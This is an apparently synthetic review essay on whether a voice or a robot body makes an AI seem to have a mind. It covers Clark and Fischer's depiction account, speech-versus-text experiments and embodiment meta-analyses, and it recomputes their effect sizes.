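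Clark and Fischer rely heavily on differences in people's willingness to join in. About half of the visitors who typed to a robot receptionist in a university building began with a greeting. The greeters were then more polite, made more small talk and disclosed more about themselves, while the others used it like an information desk. In other studies, 97% of young people returned a humanoid robot's greeting and handshake, 78% of people in a concert hall lobby greeted Smooth back, and 40% of laboratory participants answered a talking wheelchair. Clark and Fischer conclude that Reeves and Nass were wrong to think social responses are automatic. The percentages alone don't establish that, because the graded version of the cue view also predicts that fewer people will greet a wheelchair, which has fewer humanlike features than a humanoid robot. The differences between people who met the same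 machine are better evidence.

Clark and Fischer's most striking evidence comes from 90 children and teenagers who spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered 40 questions about it. 60% agreed that Robovie had feelings and 89% that a person could sell him, so at least about half must have agreed with both. Clark and Fischer explain that the name "Robovie" can refer either to the character, who has feelings, or to the machine, which can be sold. But 38% would not say whether Robovie was alive, and some placed him in between. A simpler reading is that the participants meant what they said and had begun to think of robots as a new kind of thing.

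The account also holds that people recognise someone behind the character, as they recognise a ventriloquist behind a dummy. If the advice about her sister turns out badly, the user may be cross with the assistant but will complain to the company. But Reeves and Nass's participants never reported thinking about the programmer. Clark and Fischer might reply that people can be aware of a designer without thinking of one at the time. Clark and Fischer also accept that some users don't know who controls a robot.

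Chatbots fit the account surprisingly well. Koplin and Moss point out that a raw language model simply continues a text, and that few people would take it for a conscious being. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant, though it could play a squirrel instead. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses a similar view, that language models are mere roleplayers. It notes that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. People can predict a good actor's Hamlet in the same way. But these are claims about what the system does, and a user may not realise that the assistant is a role.

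### Objections to the depiction account

Malle and Zhao (2023) raise this problem in a commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article. They object that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a robot's designers may intend it as a puppet while its owner believes it has a mind.

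Caruana and Cross argue in another commentary that many people do that. In a common type of experiment, a hidden operator controls the robot, and participants believe, without pretending, that it acts by itself. Caruana and Cross add that people's experience, behaviour and brain activity change depending on whether they believe a human controls the machine, which would be odd if they saw a puppet in either case. Dawkins and Lemoine are even harder cases, because neither described himself as playing along and Lemoine wanted people to act on his belief. A puppet's user can look for the hand inside it, but Carroll observes in his commentary that a robot's controls are usually out of sight.

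Emotions raise a different problem for the view that users play along. Fear of something fictional moves people to act much less than ordinary fear does, so someone frightened by a horror film tenses up but does not run out of the cinema. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that feelings about robots, by contrast, often lead to action. People have refused to hit or switch off robots, and soldiers have risked their lives to save them and held a funeral for one that cleared mines. Blatter and Weber-Guskar don't think this refutes the view. People may distinguish the character from the machine in thought but not in feeling, especially when the robot is in the room with them. If so, a body could matter a good deal even to users who know the robot is a machine.

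Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson think the puppet account is unnecessary. People attribute more or less humanity to one another depending on their mood, goals and what has just happened, and the same processes could explain why one person greets a robot and another doesn't, or why Beth changed her manner halfway through. They admit that this doesn't explain why people seem to switch on purpose. They also suggest a test. If people see more mind in a machine, they should be less likely to treat it as a depiction, so the account should fit worse as machines improve.

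Other objections concern whether any test could decide the matter. Bartneck, who helped to assemble the Godspeed questionnaire, complains that the theory has many concepts, vague relations between them and no experiment showing that it predicts better than its rivals. Rueben (2023) doubts that people have much insight into whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. Their behaviour may not reveal it either. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, describes a view on which two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will predict the same behaviour from it, even if only one thinks the states are real. For example, a user who believes the robot is worried about her and a user who pretends it is would both expect it to ask whether her sister has called.

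Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, replied to the commentaries on issues including the realism of social agents, anthropomorphism and the attribution of traits to robots. Their original article had already partly answered the argument from mistaken users. It said that children need years to understand depictions fully, and that adults differ in how well they appreciate how robots work, just as film-goers differ in what they know about stunt doubles. On this account, someone who takes a robot for a real agent is engaged with the character but lacks some of that appreciation. This answer saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because pretence and sincere belief now both count in its favour. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance who will lack appreciation and what they will do differently. Later experiments on what users believe come closer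 to doing that.

### Where the predictions differ

All three views are consistent with a talkative robot making a strong impression, so evidence that it does so doesn't favor any of them. The views are easier to tell apart when the words stay the same and the form changes, or when one person responds to the same machine in two ways. The table uses the graded version of the cue view.

| Situation | If cues add up | If conversation and behaviour decide | If people play along |
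|---|---|---|---|
| A voice delivers the same advice that a chat window displays | The voice seems to have more of a mind | Little changes, unless the tone adds something to the words | The character becomes more vivid, but beliefs about the machine need not change |
| A robot and an animated character talk and move identically | The robot has the edge if material presence is a cue | They seem equally minded | The robot may be easier to join in with, because its character is in the room |
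| A lifelike robot recites facts while a plain chatbot reflects on its own doubts | The robot seems to have more of a mind | The chatbot does | It depends on which character the user is willing to engage with |
| Someone asks the user whether the machine has feelings, and then whether she could sell it | More humanlike features bring more talk of feelings and more reluctance to sell | The first answer depends on what the machine has said and done | She can answer yes to both, about the character and then about the machine |
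| The robot stops in the middle of a sentence | She reacts much as she would if a person fell silent | She sees less of a mind, because it has stopped responding | She switches to the machine and checks the battery |
| Two people who know equally well how it works meet the same machine | They respond alike, apart from differences in loneliness or the wish to understand it | They differ if they draw different replies from it | One greets it and the other doesn't, though they believe the same things about it |

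## Does an AI seem to have more of a mind when people hear it than when they read it?

The most direct test of the rival views keeps the words the same and varies only whether people hear or read them. The best-known experiments of this kind used human voices. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) had some participants read a script and others hear an actor perform it, and asked them whether a human or a computer had written it.

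Across the four experiments, people were more likely to think a human had written the words when they heard them than when they read them. This happened even with a script that a computer had generated, so the voice did more than help people recognise human writing.

The first two experiments also included people who read the script as subtitles while watching someone perform it. They were no more likely to think a human had written it than people who only read it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that social cues simply add up, since seeing a human face and body move should then have had a large effect. An actor's face and voice are equally poor evidence of who wrote a script, but only the voice affected people's judgments.

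The fourth experiment tested which features of a voice have this effect. When the speech lacked natural variation in pace and intonation (the rise and fall of pitch), hearing it no longer made people more likely to think a human had written the words. Two speakers can have the same average pitch of 150 hertz (vibrations per second), but one who ranges from 100 to 200 sounds much livelier than one who stays between 140 and 160. A speaker who flattens his intonation probably changes his pace and loudness as well, so the result doesn't show that pitch alone matters. Researchers could now test that by using software to change only the pitch of a single recording.

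These findings don't show that an AI seems to have more of a mind when it speaks, because human actors did all the speaking and participants judged who wrote the words, not whether an AI has a mind. Some participants may have guessed "human" because they had just heard a human voice. The user who asks her phone about her silent sister, by contrast, already knows that a machine wrote the answer.

### Hearing an opponent

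Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, measured mental traits more directly, though still in people rather than AI. They filmed speakers explaining their views on divisive subjects. Other people watched the video, listened to the sound or read a transcript, and compared the speaker with the average person on 12 traits, from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more). Six traits mostly concerned thinking, such as being rational and logical, and six mostly concerned feeling and warmth. The researchers expected a voice to matter most when people disagreed with the speaker, because people often assume an opponent can't think properly.

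In the first experiment, 297 people each judged one of six speakers talking about abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Those who disagreed with the speaker gave an average thinking score of 0.63 if they listened and 0.06 if they read (Cohen's d = 0.55). Their average feeling scores were 0.71 and 0.27 (d = 0.40). Seeing the speaker as well made no reliable difference. Two more experiments, with 607 and 851 people, used supporters of rival candidates in the 2016 US primaries and presidential election. The effects among people who disagreed were in the same direction but smaller (d = 0.46 and 0.36 for thinking, and 0.26 and 0.29 for feeling). Among people who agreed with the speaker, results varied between experiments.

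Each speaker in those two experiments also typed a statement, and readers rated the typed statements about the same as the transcripts. This ruled out the possibility that the transcripts made the speakers look foolish because transcribed speech can read badly.

The last experiment comes closest to AI. The researchers ran eight of the transcripts through a free text-to-speech program and told listeners that someone had read the speech aloud. Among the people who disagreed, the results were:

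| | Speaker's own voice | Synthetic voice | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Feeling and warmth | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

The synthetic voice scored between the other two on thinking and did not differ reliably from either. It scored about 0.4 standard deviations below both on feeling, so a poor synthetic voice made a speaker seem colder than no voice at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any voice is a cue to mind, but it fits the argument that listeners respond to the signs of thought and feeling in a voice.

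The synthetic voices varied in pitch less than half as much as the natural ones, with standard deviations of 23 and 51 hertz. This could account for why the natural voices seemed more humanlike. Speakers whose pitch varied more seemed more humanlike, and once the researchers allowed for pitch variation, the natural voices had no reliable advantage left. The percentage of pauses could account for the difference in the same way. But pitch variation and pauses rose and fell together so closely across the recordings that Schroeder and colleagues couldn't tell which one mattered. Their measure of pauses was also crude. It counted every hundredth of a second in which the software detected no pitch, which would include consonants such as "s". By that measure, pauses made up 61% of the natural recordings.

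### Adding a voice to a chatbot

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test with a machine. In the study, 2,165 American adults used what looked like a language model but gave scripted answers. Each participant clicked a button to ask it 20 set questions about health, careers, medicines, travel and cooking. Every answer appeared in a speech bubble after a two-second wait, and two of the system's four versions also read it aloud in a synthetic female voice. The versions differed too in whether the answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

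At the end, participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on authenticity, humanness, awareness, realism and competence, for a maximum of 25 points. Those who had heard the voice gave higher totals. The reported coefficient was 0.36, which needs some unpacking. The researchers used sum coding, which measures each condition's distance from the overall average. If they gave speech the value +1 and text the value −1, as is usual, the model works like this:

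average with speech = overall average + 0.36

average with text only = overall average − 0.36

The two differ by 0.72 points on the 25-point scale, an average of about a seventh of a point on each of the five ratings.

Readers who are unsure about the coding can estimate the size of the effect from the test statistic, t, which doesn't depend on it. With two groups of about equal size,

d ≈ 2t ÷ √N = (2 × 3.85) ÷ √2,165 ≈ 0.17

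The difference is slightly below the conventional threshold for a small effect. If scores followed a bell curve, about 57 in 100 of the people who heard the voice would score above the average of those who only read, compared with 50 in 100 if the voice had no effect. With so many participants, chance alone would be unlikely to produce even this small a difference.

The experiment controlled wording better than most comparisons of speech and text, because both groups got exactly the same words. Its implications for perceived mind are less clear. Only one of the five ratings concerned awareness, and the total could rise because a system with a voice seemed more realistic. Participants also never spoke to the system or chose what to ask. Those who heard the answer could read it too, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a voice to text, which differs from asking a smart speaker with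 no screen. Totals were similar whether the answer used "I" or "the system", so the effect was at least not a general response to anything humanlike.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of system to compare four generations, with 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78. Adding speech consistently raised anthropomorphism, with no sign that the increase depended on generation. Participants aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less competent, humanlike, natural, conscious and lifelike overall. Because the two papers used such similar methods, the later one is better evidence of who shows the effect than of whether it would hold under a different design.

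Heyselaar suggests that social responses to machines fade as the machines become familiar. If familiarity weakened the effect of a voice, the effect might be smallest in the generation that grew up with talking phones. Young adults were more sceptical of the system in general, but they seem to have responded to its voice much as older adults did. However, detecting a difference between generations in such a small effect would take a great many people, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

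### When the conversation is live

Results are less clear-cut when people hold a real conversation. *Speaking or Writing* (Holmberg, Sikström and Riveiro, 2026) randomly assigned people to a mental health assessment chatbot that used either text or voice. The 62 neurotypical participants showed no reliable difference in how much they anthropomorphised it. The 45 participants with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tended to anthropomorphise it less when it used voice.

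Finding no difference among neurotypical participants doesn't contradict Cohn and colleagues. With about 31 people in each condition, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least about 0.7, roughly four times the effect in the 2024 experiment. The result for participants with ADHD is more surprising because it is in the opposite direction. Holmberg and colleagues think a likely cause is that the chatbot's response time differed between text and voice. A pause that people don't notice in a chat window can be uncomfortable in speech, and people with ADHD may find waiting particularly hard.

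Current products are quite different from both scripted answers and slow chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, which means it listens and speaks at the same time, so it can handle interruptions and a listener's "mm-hm". *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes the move from text to voice as "a discontinuous jump in risk", arguing that synthetic speech makes a system seem more like a person even to users who know it is artificial. But it also points to clear gaps in research on how people experience full-duplex systems. Cohn and colleagues' result looks more like a small step than a jump. A voice that interrupts, laughs and answers immediately could have a much larger effect than one reading out a travel tip, but this has not yet been shown.

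Several recent projects use live or conversational speech, but most of them don't directly measure whether people see a mind in the AI. *Human or Machine?* (2026) extends the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, to conversations where both sides speak. This tests whether a system can pass for human, but a user could find a voice obviously artificial and still think the AI understands her. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) examines voices that seem to come from a particular place in the room. Its questionnaire covers whether users felt that they and the agent were in the same room and understood each other, so it measures social presence more than perceived mind.

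*Future You* (2025) comes closer to comparing hearing an AI with reading it. Participants talked with an AI version of their future selves through text, voice or a talking avatar, and the same language model, Claude 4, ran all three. But the voice was a clone of the participant's own. Hearing your own voice as your future self is unusual, so any effect might not carry over to an ordinary assistant. This is presumably one reason the study included a neutral voice as a baseline.

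### Voice and agency

Information systems researchers Schmitt, Zierau and colleagues (2023) predict in *The Role of AI-Based Artifacts' Voice Capabilities for Agency Attribution* that the better a system speaks, the more readily users will think it can act by itself in pursuit of goals. They expect the strength of this relationship to depend on how much the system can actually do, on uncertainty and on the user. In an interview for LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), Schmitt explains this relationship by stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to something new as one learned to respond to something similar. People have spent their lives hearing voices from beings with goals of their own, so on this account they tend to treat a talking machine as if it had goals too.

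The interview presents the link between lifelike voices and overestimated abilities as a finding, but Schmitt says it is based on a review of earlier research and real cases, so it is better read as a hypothesis that fits those cases. Someone may also think a smart speaker is more capable than a chatbot because it can turn on the lights, regardless of how it sounds.

The experiments with human speakers give the hypothesis some indirect support. In all four of Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, voice affected ratings of thinking more than ratings of feeling. They hadn't predicted this, and suggest it may have happened because the speakers were giving reasons for their opinions rather than describing their emotions. If the pattern holds for machines, speech should raise perceived agency more than perceived experience, and a flat synthetic voice might raise agency while lowering experience.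 Cohn and colleagues' experiment used a single anthropomorphism total, which can't show such differences.

### What makes a synthetic voice seem human

The text-to-speech program in the 2017 experiment was poor by today's standards, so its coldness may not be typical of current voices. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial systems. Actors playing customer-service staff improvised 120 short replies, and the systems spoke the same words. Listeners heard the customer and then two versions of the reply. Half of them had to choose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half the one they would prefer to talk to.

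When listeners compared synthetic voices with the original actors, they picked the synthetic voice as more human only 19% of the time on average, but preferred to talk to it 36% of the time. They chose one system, from the company Cartesia, about as often as the actors (49%) when asked which they preferred to talk to, even though it sounded less human to them. The systems spoke their lines without any information about the conversation, which may have made them sound less realistic.

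Listeners preferred to talk to voices with more varied pitch, but varied pitch did not make a voice sound more human. This seems to contradict Schroeder and Epley, but commercial voices may already vary enough in pitch to avoid sounding mechanical, so further variation makes them sound livelier without making them sound more human. As Girard and colleagues point out, a bored or curt employee can sound more human than an enthusiastic one. The results for pauses also differ from the earlier work. Voices that paused more often between clauses were less likely to sound human, whereas in the 2017 recordings a higher percentage of pauses was associated with seeming more humanlike. Perhaps pauses help only when they fall where a thinking person would hesitate.

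Variation may also need to suit what the speaker is saying. In *Do Prosody and Embodiment Influence the Perceived Naturalness*, 40 people listened to dialogues between virtual agents. Agents with a human voice seemed more natural and more alive when their prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) fitted the dialogue. Listeners also judge how human a voice sounds partly by the words. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, or MPIEA (2026), reports an experiment in which altered sentences sounded less human than the originals, in both real and synthetic voices. The effect disappeared for Spanish and Turkish speakers who didn't know German, the language of the recordings.

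Speaking expressively may also add less to a machine's social appeal than to a person's. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025), 40 Chinese speakers rated 320 recordings on 16 qualities. Half were human voices and half were AI clones of the same voices, and each speaker sounded confident in some recordings and doubtful in others. Human voices scored higher on most qualities, including humanlikeness and emotional richness. The more expressive human voices were also more socially appealing, but expressiveness did not predict social appeal among the clones.

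Chen, Pell and Jiang conclude that listeners class AI voices as an out-group and don't fully apply to them the habits they use with human speakers. If so, making an AI voice more expressive might not make it seem more sincere. But in confident speech the cloned voices were clearly lower in pitch than the people they imitated (d = 0.66), and listeners may have been reacting to other flaws in the imitation. Listeners also took some account of how the clones spoke. A confident tone improved the clones' ratings, and on several social qualities it improved them more than it improved the humans' ratings.

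These differences make it risky to generalise from one voice. In Girard and colleagues' study, how human the voices sounded varied about 0.8 times as much within a company as between the companies' systems. Cohn and colleagues used a single voice in the 2024 experiment, and another voice from the same company might have produced an effect twice as large or no effect.

### Separating the voice from everything else

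When a typed conversation becomes a spoken one, the sound of a voice is added, but delay (as in the mental health study) and errors tend to change too. A speech system may transcribe "my sister" as "my system" and give advice about a computer, and a user who judges minds by conversation will then see less of a mind in it. Typed text avoids that mistake, so an error-prone voice mode could seem to have less of a mind for reasons unrelated to how it sounds. Voices also vary in expressiveness between products, so "voice" is hardly a single condition.

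Content is the hardest to deal with, because people may say different things aloud than they would type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, but they also covered a wider range of ideas. If the user with the silent sister says more aloud than she would type, she may get a more perceptive reply and credit the AI with understanding because of its words rather than its voice.

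Hamada and Gu (2026) explain in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* that if people converse freely, a randomised experiment measures the total effect of a change such as adding a face, including its effect on what both sides say. It can't isolate the direct effect. Their own software adds an animated face to a commercial voice service, but the same reasoning applies to adding a voice. Researchers can't solve this afterwards by comparing only conversations of similar quality. Suppose that speaking gets most people to open up, while only unusually forthcoming people do so when typing. Comparing the intimate spoken conversations with the intimate typed ones would then compare ordinary people with unusually forthcoming ones, which loses the benefit of random assignment. Researchers who want to measure the direct effect have to fix the content in advance.

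A company deciding whether to launch a voice mode should care about the total effect, but the dispute over whether a voice is itself a cue to mind is about the direct effect. An experiment in two stages could measure both. In the first stage, people would talk freely with one language model about a problem of their own. The researchers would randomly assign them to type or speak, and separately to read or hear the replies. Because some people would speak but read the replies, the researchers could separate the effect of talking aloud from the effect of hearing an answer.

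In the second stage, new participants would follow recordings of those conversations, knowing that an AI had produced the replies. They would get the replies as text, in a flat synthetic voice or in an expressive one, with the same words, delays and misunderstandings in every version. The researchers would use many voices and have agency and experience rated separately. They could also borrow from *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, for which Alvarado, Ward and Lameris built an AI partner for a cooperative game and varied independently whether it used words and whether it used suitable prosody. Including an agent that hums encouragingly but says nothing would help show how much the melody of speech can do without language.

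If hearing any voice leads people to see more of a mind, even the flat version should score higher than the text. If listeners are responding to signs of thinking, only the expressive version should. If the effect depends on conversation, any advantage for speech should appear mainly in the first stage. The researchers would need about 550 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Cohn and colleagues found.

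## Does a physical robot seem to have more of a mind than an agent on a screen?

Adding speech to an AI's written answers makes it seem slightly more humanlike. A robot also has a physical body and is usually in the room with the user, and many robotics researchers expect these to matter too. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, concludes that embodiment "actively amplifies" the social, cognitive and emotional effects of artificial agents. It cites an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from a voice-only or virtual one. But when researchers pooled the results of many such comparisons, they found no significant advantage for robots in the room.

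### Reviews that disagree

In a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, Li found that people generally responded better to a robot in the room than to the same robot on video or to a virtual character. They also performed better with the robot in the room than on video. But people responded no differently to a robot and a virtual character when both were on a screen. Li therefore attributed the advantage to the robot's presence in the room rather than to its physical body.

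Few of these experiments isolated the effect of the robot's physical presence. Mara and colleagues found that only four compared a humanoid robot in the room with a video recording of it, and that few of the experiments that used an animated version kept everything else the same. Deng and colleagues later reviewed 65 experiments, but only six of the publications compared a live robot with video of the same robot. The results were inconclusive, and in two cases the on-screen version did better.

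Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, did a meta-analysis, averaging the results of studies that compared a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found 77 relevant publications, but only 10 to 12 studies for each outcome reported enough data. They expressed the difference between the two forms in each study as a correlation, r, and adjusted it for the unreliability of the questionnaires. They also dropped outliers, including three of the 12 studies of social presence, though they report that keeping the outliers did not significantly change the results.

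*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* used similar methods to study acceptance, which includes trust, enjoyment and the intention to use a robot. It drew on 30 studies with 1,944 participants. The two analyses probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

| Outcome | Studies in the average | r | 95% interval for r | The same interval as d |
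|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.015 | −0.178 to 0.151 | −0.36 to 0.31 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | −0.90 to 0.08 |
| Acceptance | 25 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.32 |

The sign of r depends on which form the researchers gave the higher code, so the signs matter less here than how far each interval extends. All four intervals include zero, so none of the averages is statistically significant.

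### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

The last column of the table converts r into Cohen's d, using the formula for two groups of equal size:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

For anthropomorphism, the interval for d runs from about −0.36 to 0.31. Adding a voice to text had an effect of about 0.17 in Cohn and colleagues' large experiment. These studies are therefore consistent with a robot's presence having up to about twice the effect of a voice, in either direction. The interval for social presence includes a large effect.

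To show that two forms are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit were a d of 0.2, the interval for r would have to lie between about −0.1 and 0.1, and none of the four intervals does. These figures therefore don't establish Esterwood and colleagues' conclusion that robots on screens are "viable alternatives" for research.

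The studies also disagreed with each other more than chance would explain, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. They measure it with a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each study's result lies from the average, giving more weight to precise studies. If all the studies were estimating the same true effect, Q should be about one less than the number of studies. For the 11 studies of anthropomorphism that would be 10, but Q was 28.11. Another statistic, I², gives the excess as a share of the total:

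I² = (28.11 − 10) ÷ 28.11 = 64%

About two-thirds of the variation between the results therefore probably reflects real differences between the studies, such as their robots, tasks or participants. I² was 79% for social presence and 75% for engagement. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true correlation for anthropomorphism could range from about −0.35 in some settings to 0.35 in others. The average could be close to zero because a robot's presence makes it seem more humanlike in some settings and less so in others.

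The type of display might explain some of this. In the seven studies of social presence that used ordinary screens, the average correlation was −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.04), while in the four that used virtual reality it was almost zero (−0.45 to 0.45). A headset can make a robot seem close by, so combining the two kinds of study could hide an effect of ordinary screens. In Mara and colleagues' experiment with the child-sized robot Roboy, the scene's immediacy averaged 4.88 out of 7 for people who watched it live, 4.48 in virtual reality and 3.43 on an ordinary screen. Esterwood and colleagues think the type of display is unlikely to matter, because neither average correlation was statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion.

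Earlier reviewers had a different problem, because counting the experiments that favour each form gives a tiny difference as much weight as a huge one. Suppose seven experiments favour the robot in the room by a d of 0.05 and three favour the screen by 0.3. The count favours the robot, but the average difference slightly favours the screen. Counting only significant results can instead hide a real difference. If the robot's true advantage were a d of 0.4 and each experiment had 25 people per group, only about 28 in 100 experiments would find a significant difference. A reviewer might then conclude that the effect is usually absent, even though it was present in every experiment. Meta-analysis avoids both errors, but it can't make up for having only nine or 11 small studies.

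A meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. According to Esterwood and colleagues, it found that physical robots did better on objective measures, such as observed behaviour, but not on subjective ones, such as questionnaires. Esterwood's team found no significant effect on objective measures of engagement, which they present as contradicting Roesler's result. But they had only five such studies, and their interval ran from −0.61 to 0.26, so both findings could easily be right.

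If Roesler and colleagues are right, people might treat a robot in the room differently without saying that it has more of a mind. This could be implicit attribution, but there are simpler explanations. For example, people may look at a robot for longer because it could bump into them. None of the outcomes in the table directly measures perceived mind. Many of the studies of anthropomorphism used the Godspeed questionnaire, on which a robot can score higher by moving more smoothly.

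### Robots that can hold a conversation

Most of the robots in these reviews predate capable language models. Li's survey appeared in 2015, and Esterwood's team finished their search in June 2024. Earlier robots typically followed a script or depended on a hidden operator, as Roboy did, so their looks and movements may have influenced people's impressions more than their conversation did. Researchers can now run the same language model in a robot and in a chat window, which lets them compare forms of AI that converse equally well.

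*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 as a typed chat, a voice and a humanoid robot called Pepper. For the voice version, Pepper spoke from behind a black screen, so both spoken versions sounded the same. Each of the 32 participants used all three versions, in varying order, for one of four types of task: writing a story with the AI, choosing what to pack for a trip, following its instructions for making a drink, or haggling with it over a second-hand item.

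Ratings of anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence did not differ significantly between the forms. The study had only 32 participants, so it could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings varied widely.

The conversations differed more clearly. People wrote longer messages in the typed chat than they spoke to the voice or the robot, especially when making up a story. Failures, such as interruptions, misheard words and nonsensical answers, were most common with the hidden voice, less common with the visible robot and least common with text. Satisfaction was higher for text than for the voice, and marginally higher than for the robot. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences in satisfaction to the failures.

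The visible robot probably had fewer failures than the hidden one because people could see it lower its arms, tilt its head and shift its gaze when it finished speaking. One participant said the head tilt helped them tell whether Pepper was thinking, whereas with the hidden voice it was unclear what was going on. This fits the view that a body matters because of what it adds to the conversation. The robot's errors also make the ratings harder to interpret. Text had no body but also fewer errors, so the robot's errors could have cancelled out any boost from seeing its body.

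The interviews suggest that the robot had effects that did not show up in the ratings. Someone making a drink wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". Four people who were writing stories felt uncomfortable or under pressure while Pepper waited for them. One of them was more comfortable with text because it involved "no accountability". This person said the robot was so smart that it felt like talking to a person who might remember what was said.

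These comments could be a sign that participants saw a mind in the robot, since people usually feel watched by someone who can judge them. But only a few people made them, and a portrait with staring eyes can also make someone uneasy. Clark and Fischer could say that these participants were engaged with the character Pepper represents but rated the machine itself.

A similar experiment had a very different result. In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?* (Biswas and Murray, 2026), 32 people talked with the same language model, Llama 3.2, through both the robot Pepper and a laptop. They rated Pepper significantly higher on naturalness, on seeming like a social entity and on how connected they felt to it, and all of them preferred it to the laptop.

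Participants also rated Pepper's answers as more relevant, although the same model produced the answers on the laptop. Either the conversations went differently, or a good impression of the robot raised all of its ratings. In the second case, it would be hard to tell whether any single rating measures what it is supposed to. People who try a robot and a laptop in one session may also guess which one the researchers hope they will like, and Pepper is more of a novelty. "Social entity" is the closest of these measures to perceived mind, but a person could see a robot as a social entity without thinking it understands or feels anything.

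*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoided direct comparison by having each of its 60 participants meet either a robot or a chatbot, but not both. Participants read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in difficulty, and then talked about her with GPT-4o, which spoke through the robot Pepper or a chatbot on a laptop, in either an empathetic or a neutral tone. Social presence, trust and likeability did not differ significantly between the four groups. On average, people who met the robot offered to volunteer 3.7 hours to help Katie, and those who met the chatbot offered 3.8.

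These results are weak evidence against an effect. With 30 people per form, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.7 or more, and they compared four groups of 15, an even less sensitive test. They also apparently misreported the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation) as 26, when an analysis of 60 people in four groups should have 56. They may have analysed only half the data or copied the wrong number.

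People can also find a robot less helpful than a simpler device. In *Botson* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot for research, users rated a voice-only version of GPT-4o more helpful than the robot running the same model (4.33 against 2.83). On average, they trusted neither one more to give correct or useful answers. They thought conversation flowed better with the voice-only version, partly because its voice was more natural. The two differed in voice as well as body, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the body alone.

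People who interact with a robot may not suspect that a person is controlling it. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people interact with a robot that could answer questions and take a package from them. GPT-4o-mini controlled the robot for half the participants, and a hidden person controlled it for the rest. Participants identified the controller correctly in 71 of 136 interactions (52%), about the rate expected from guessing. They answered "AI" 103 times, including 50 times when a person was in control. Both controllers used the same synthetic voice, and the researchers slowed the AI down to match a person's typing. Nobody took the same test with an agent on a screen, so it isn't clear how much the robot's body contributed to these results.

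### A better body or a better voice

The *Botson* comparison raises the question of how much a body matters relative to a good voice. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) varied the two separately. Its three-minute videos showed a travel assistant called Otto as either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. Otto always had the same script and spoke in one of four voices: an old text-to-speech voice, a newer AI-generated one, a human voice or a human voice edited to sound robotic. Each of the 785 participants whose data the study used watched one video online and filled in the Godspeed questionnaire. The main analysis left out the edited voice because participants found it unclear or unpleasant.

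Both the body and the voice significantly affected anthropomorphism, but to very different degrees. The F statistics that the researchers report allow an estimate of the share of the variation that each one explains, after setting aside the other's effect:

share = (F × df₁) ÷ (F × df₁ + df₂)

Here df₁ is the number of versions minus one, and df₂ is 594. For the voice, F was 43.5 and df₁ was 2, so the share is about 13%. For the body, F was 6.0 and df₁ was 1, so the share is about 1%.

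The smart speaker scored slightly higher than the robot, the opposite of what we would expect if a body were a cue to mind. A humanlike face may lead people to expect humanlike movement, which this robot lacked. The questionnaire's item on movement would also lower a stiff robot's score more than that of a speaker, which nobody expects to move. Neither the body nor the voice significantly affected perceived intelligence or trust.

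The experiment is good evidence that voice quality can matter more than a robot's appearance. It provides little evidence about physical presence, because everyone watched on a screen. The researchers also collected data for one version at a time over two weeks and did not assign people to versions at random. Differences between the people who signed up on different days could explain the small effect of the body, though probably not the large effect of the voice.

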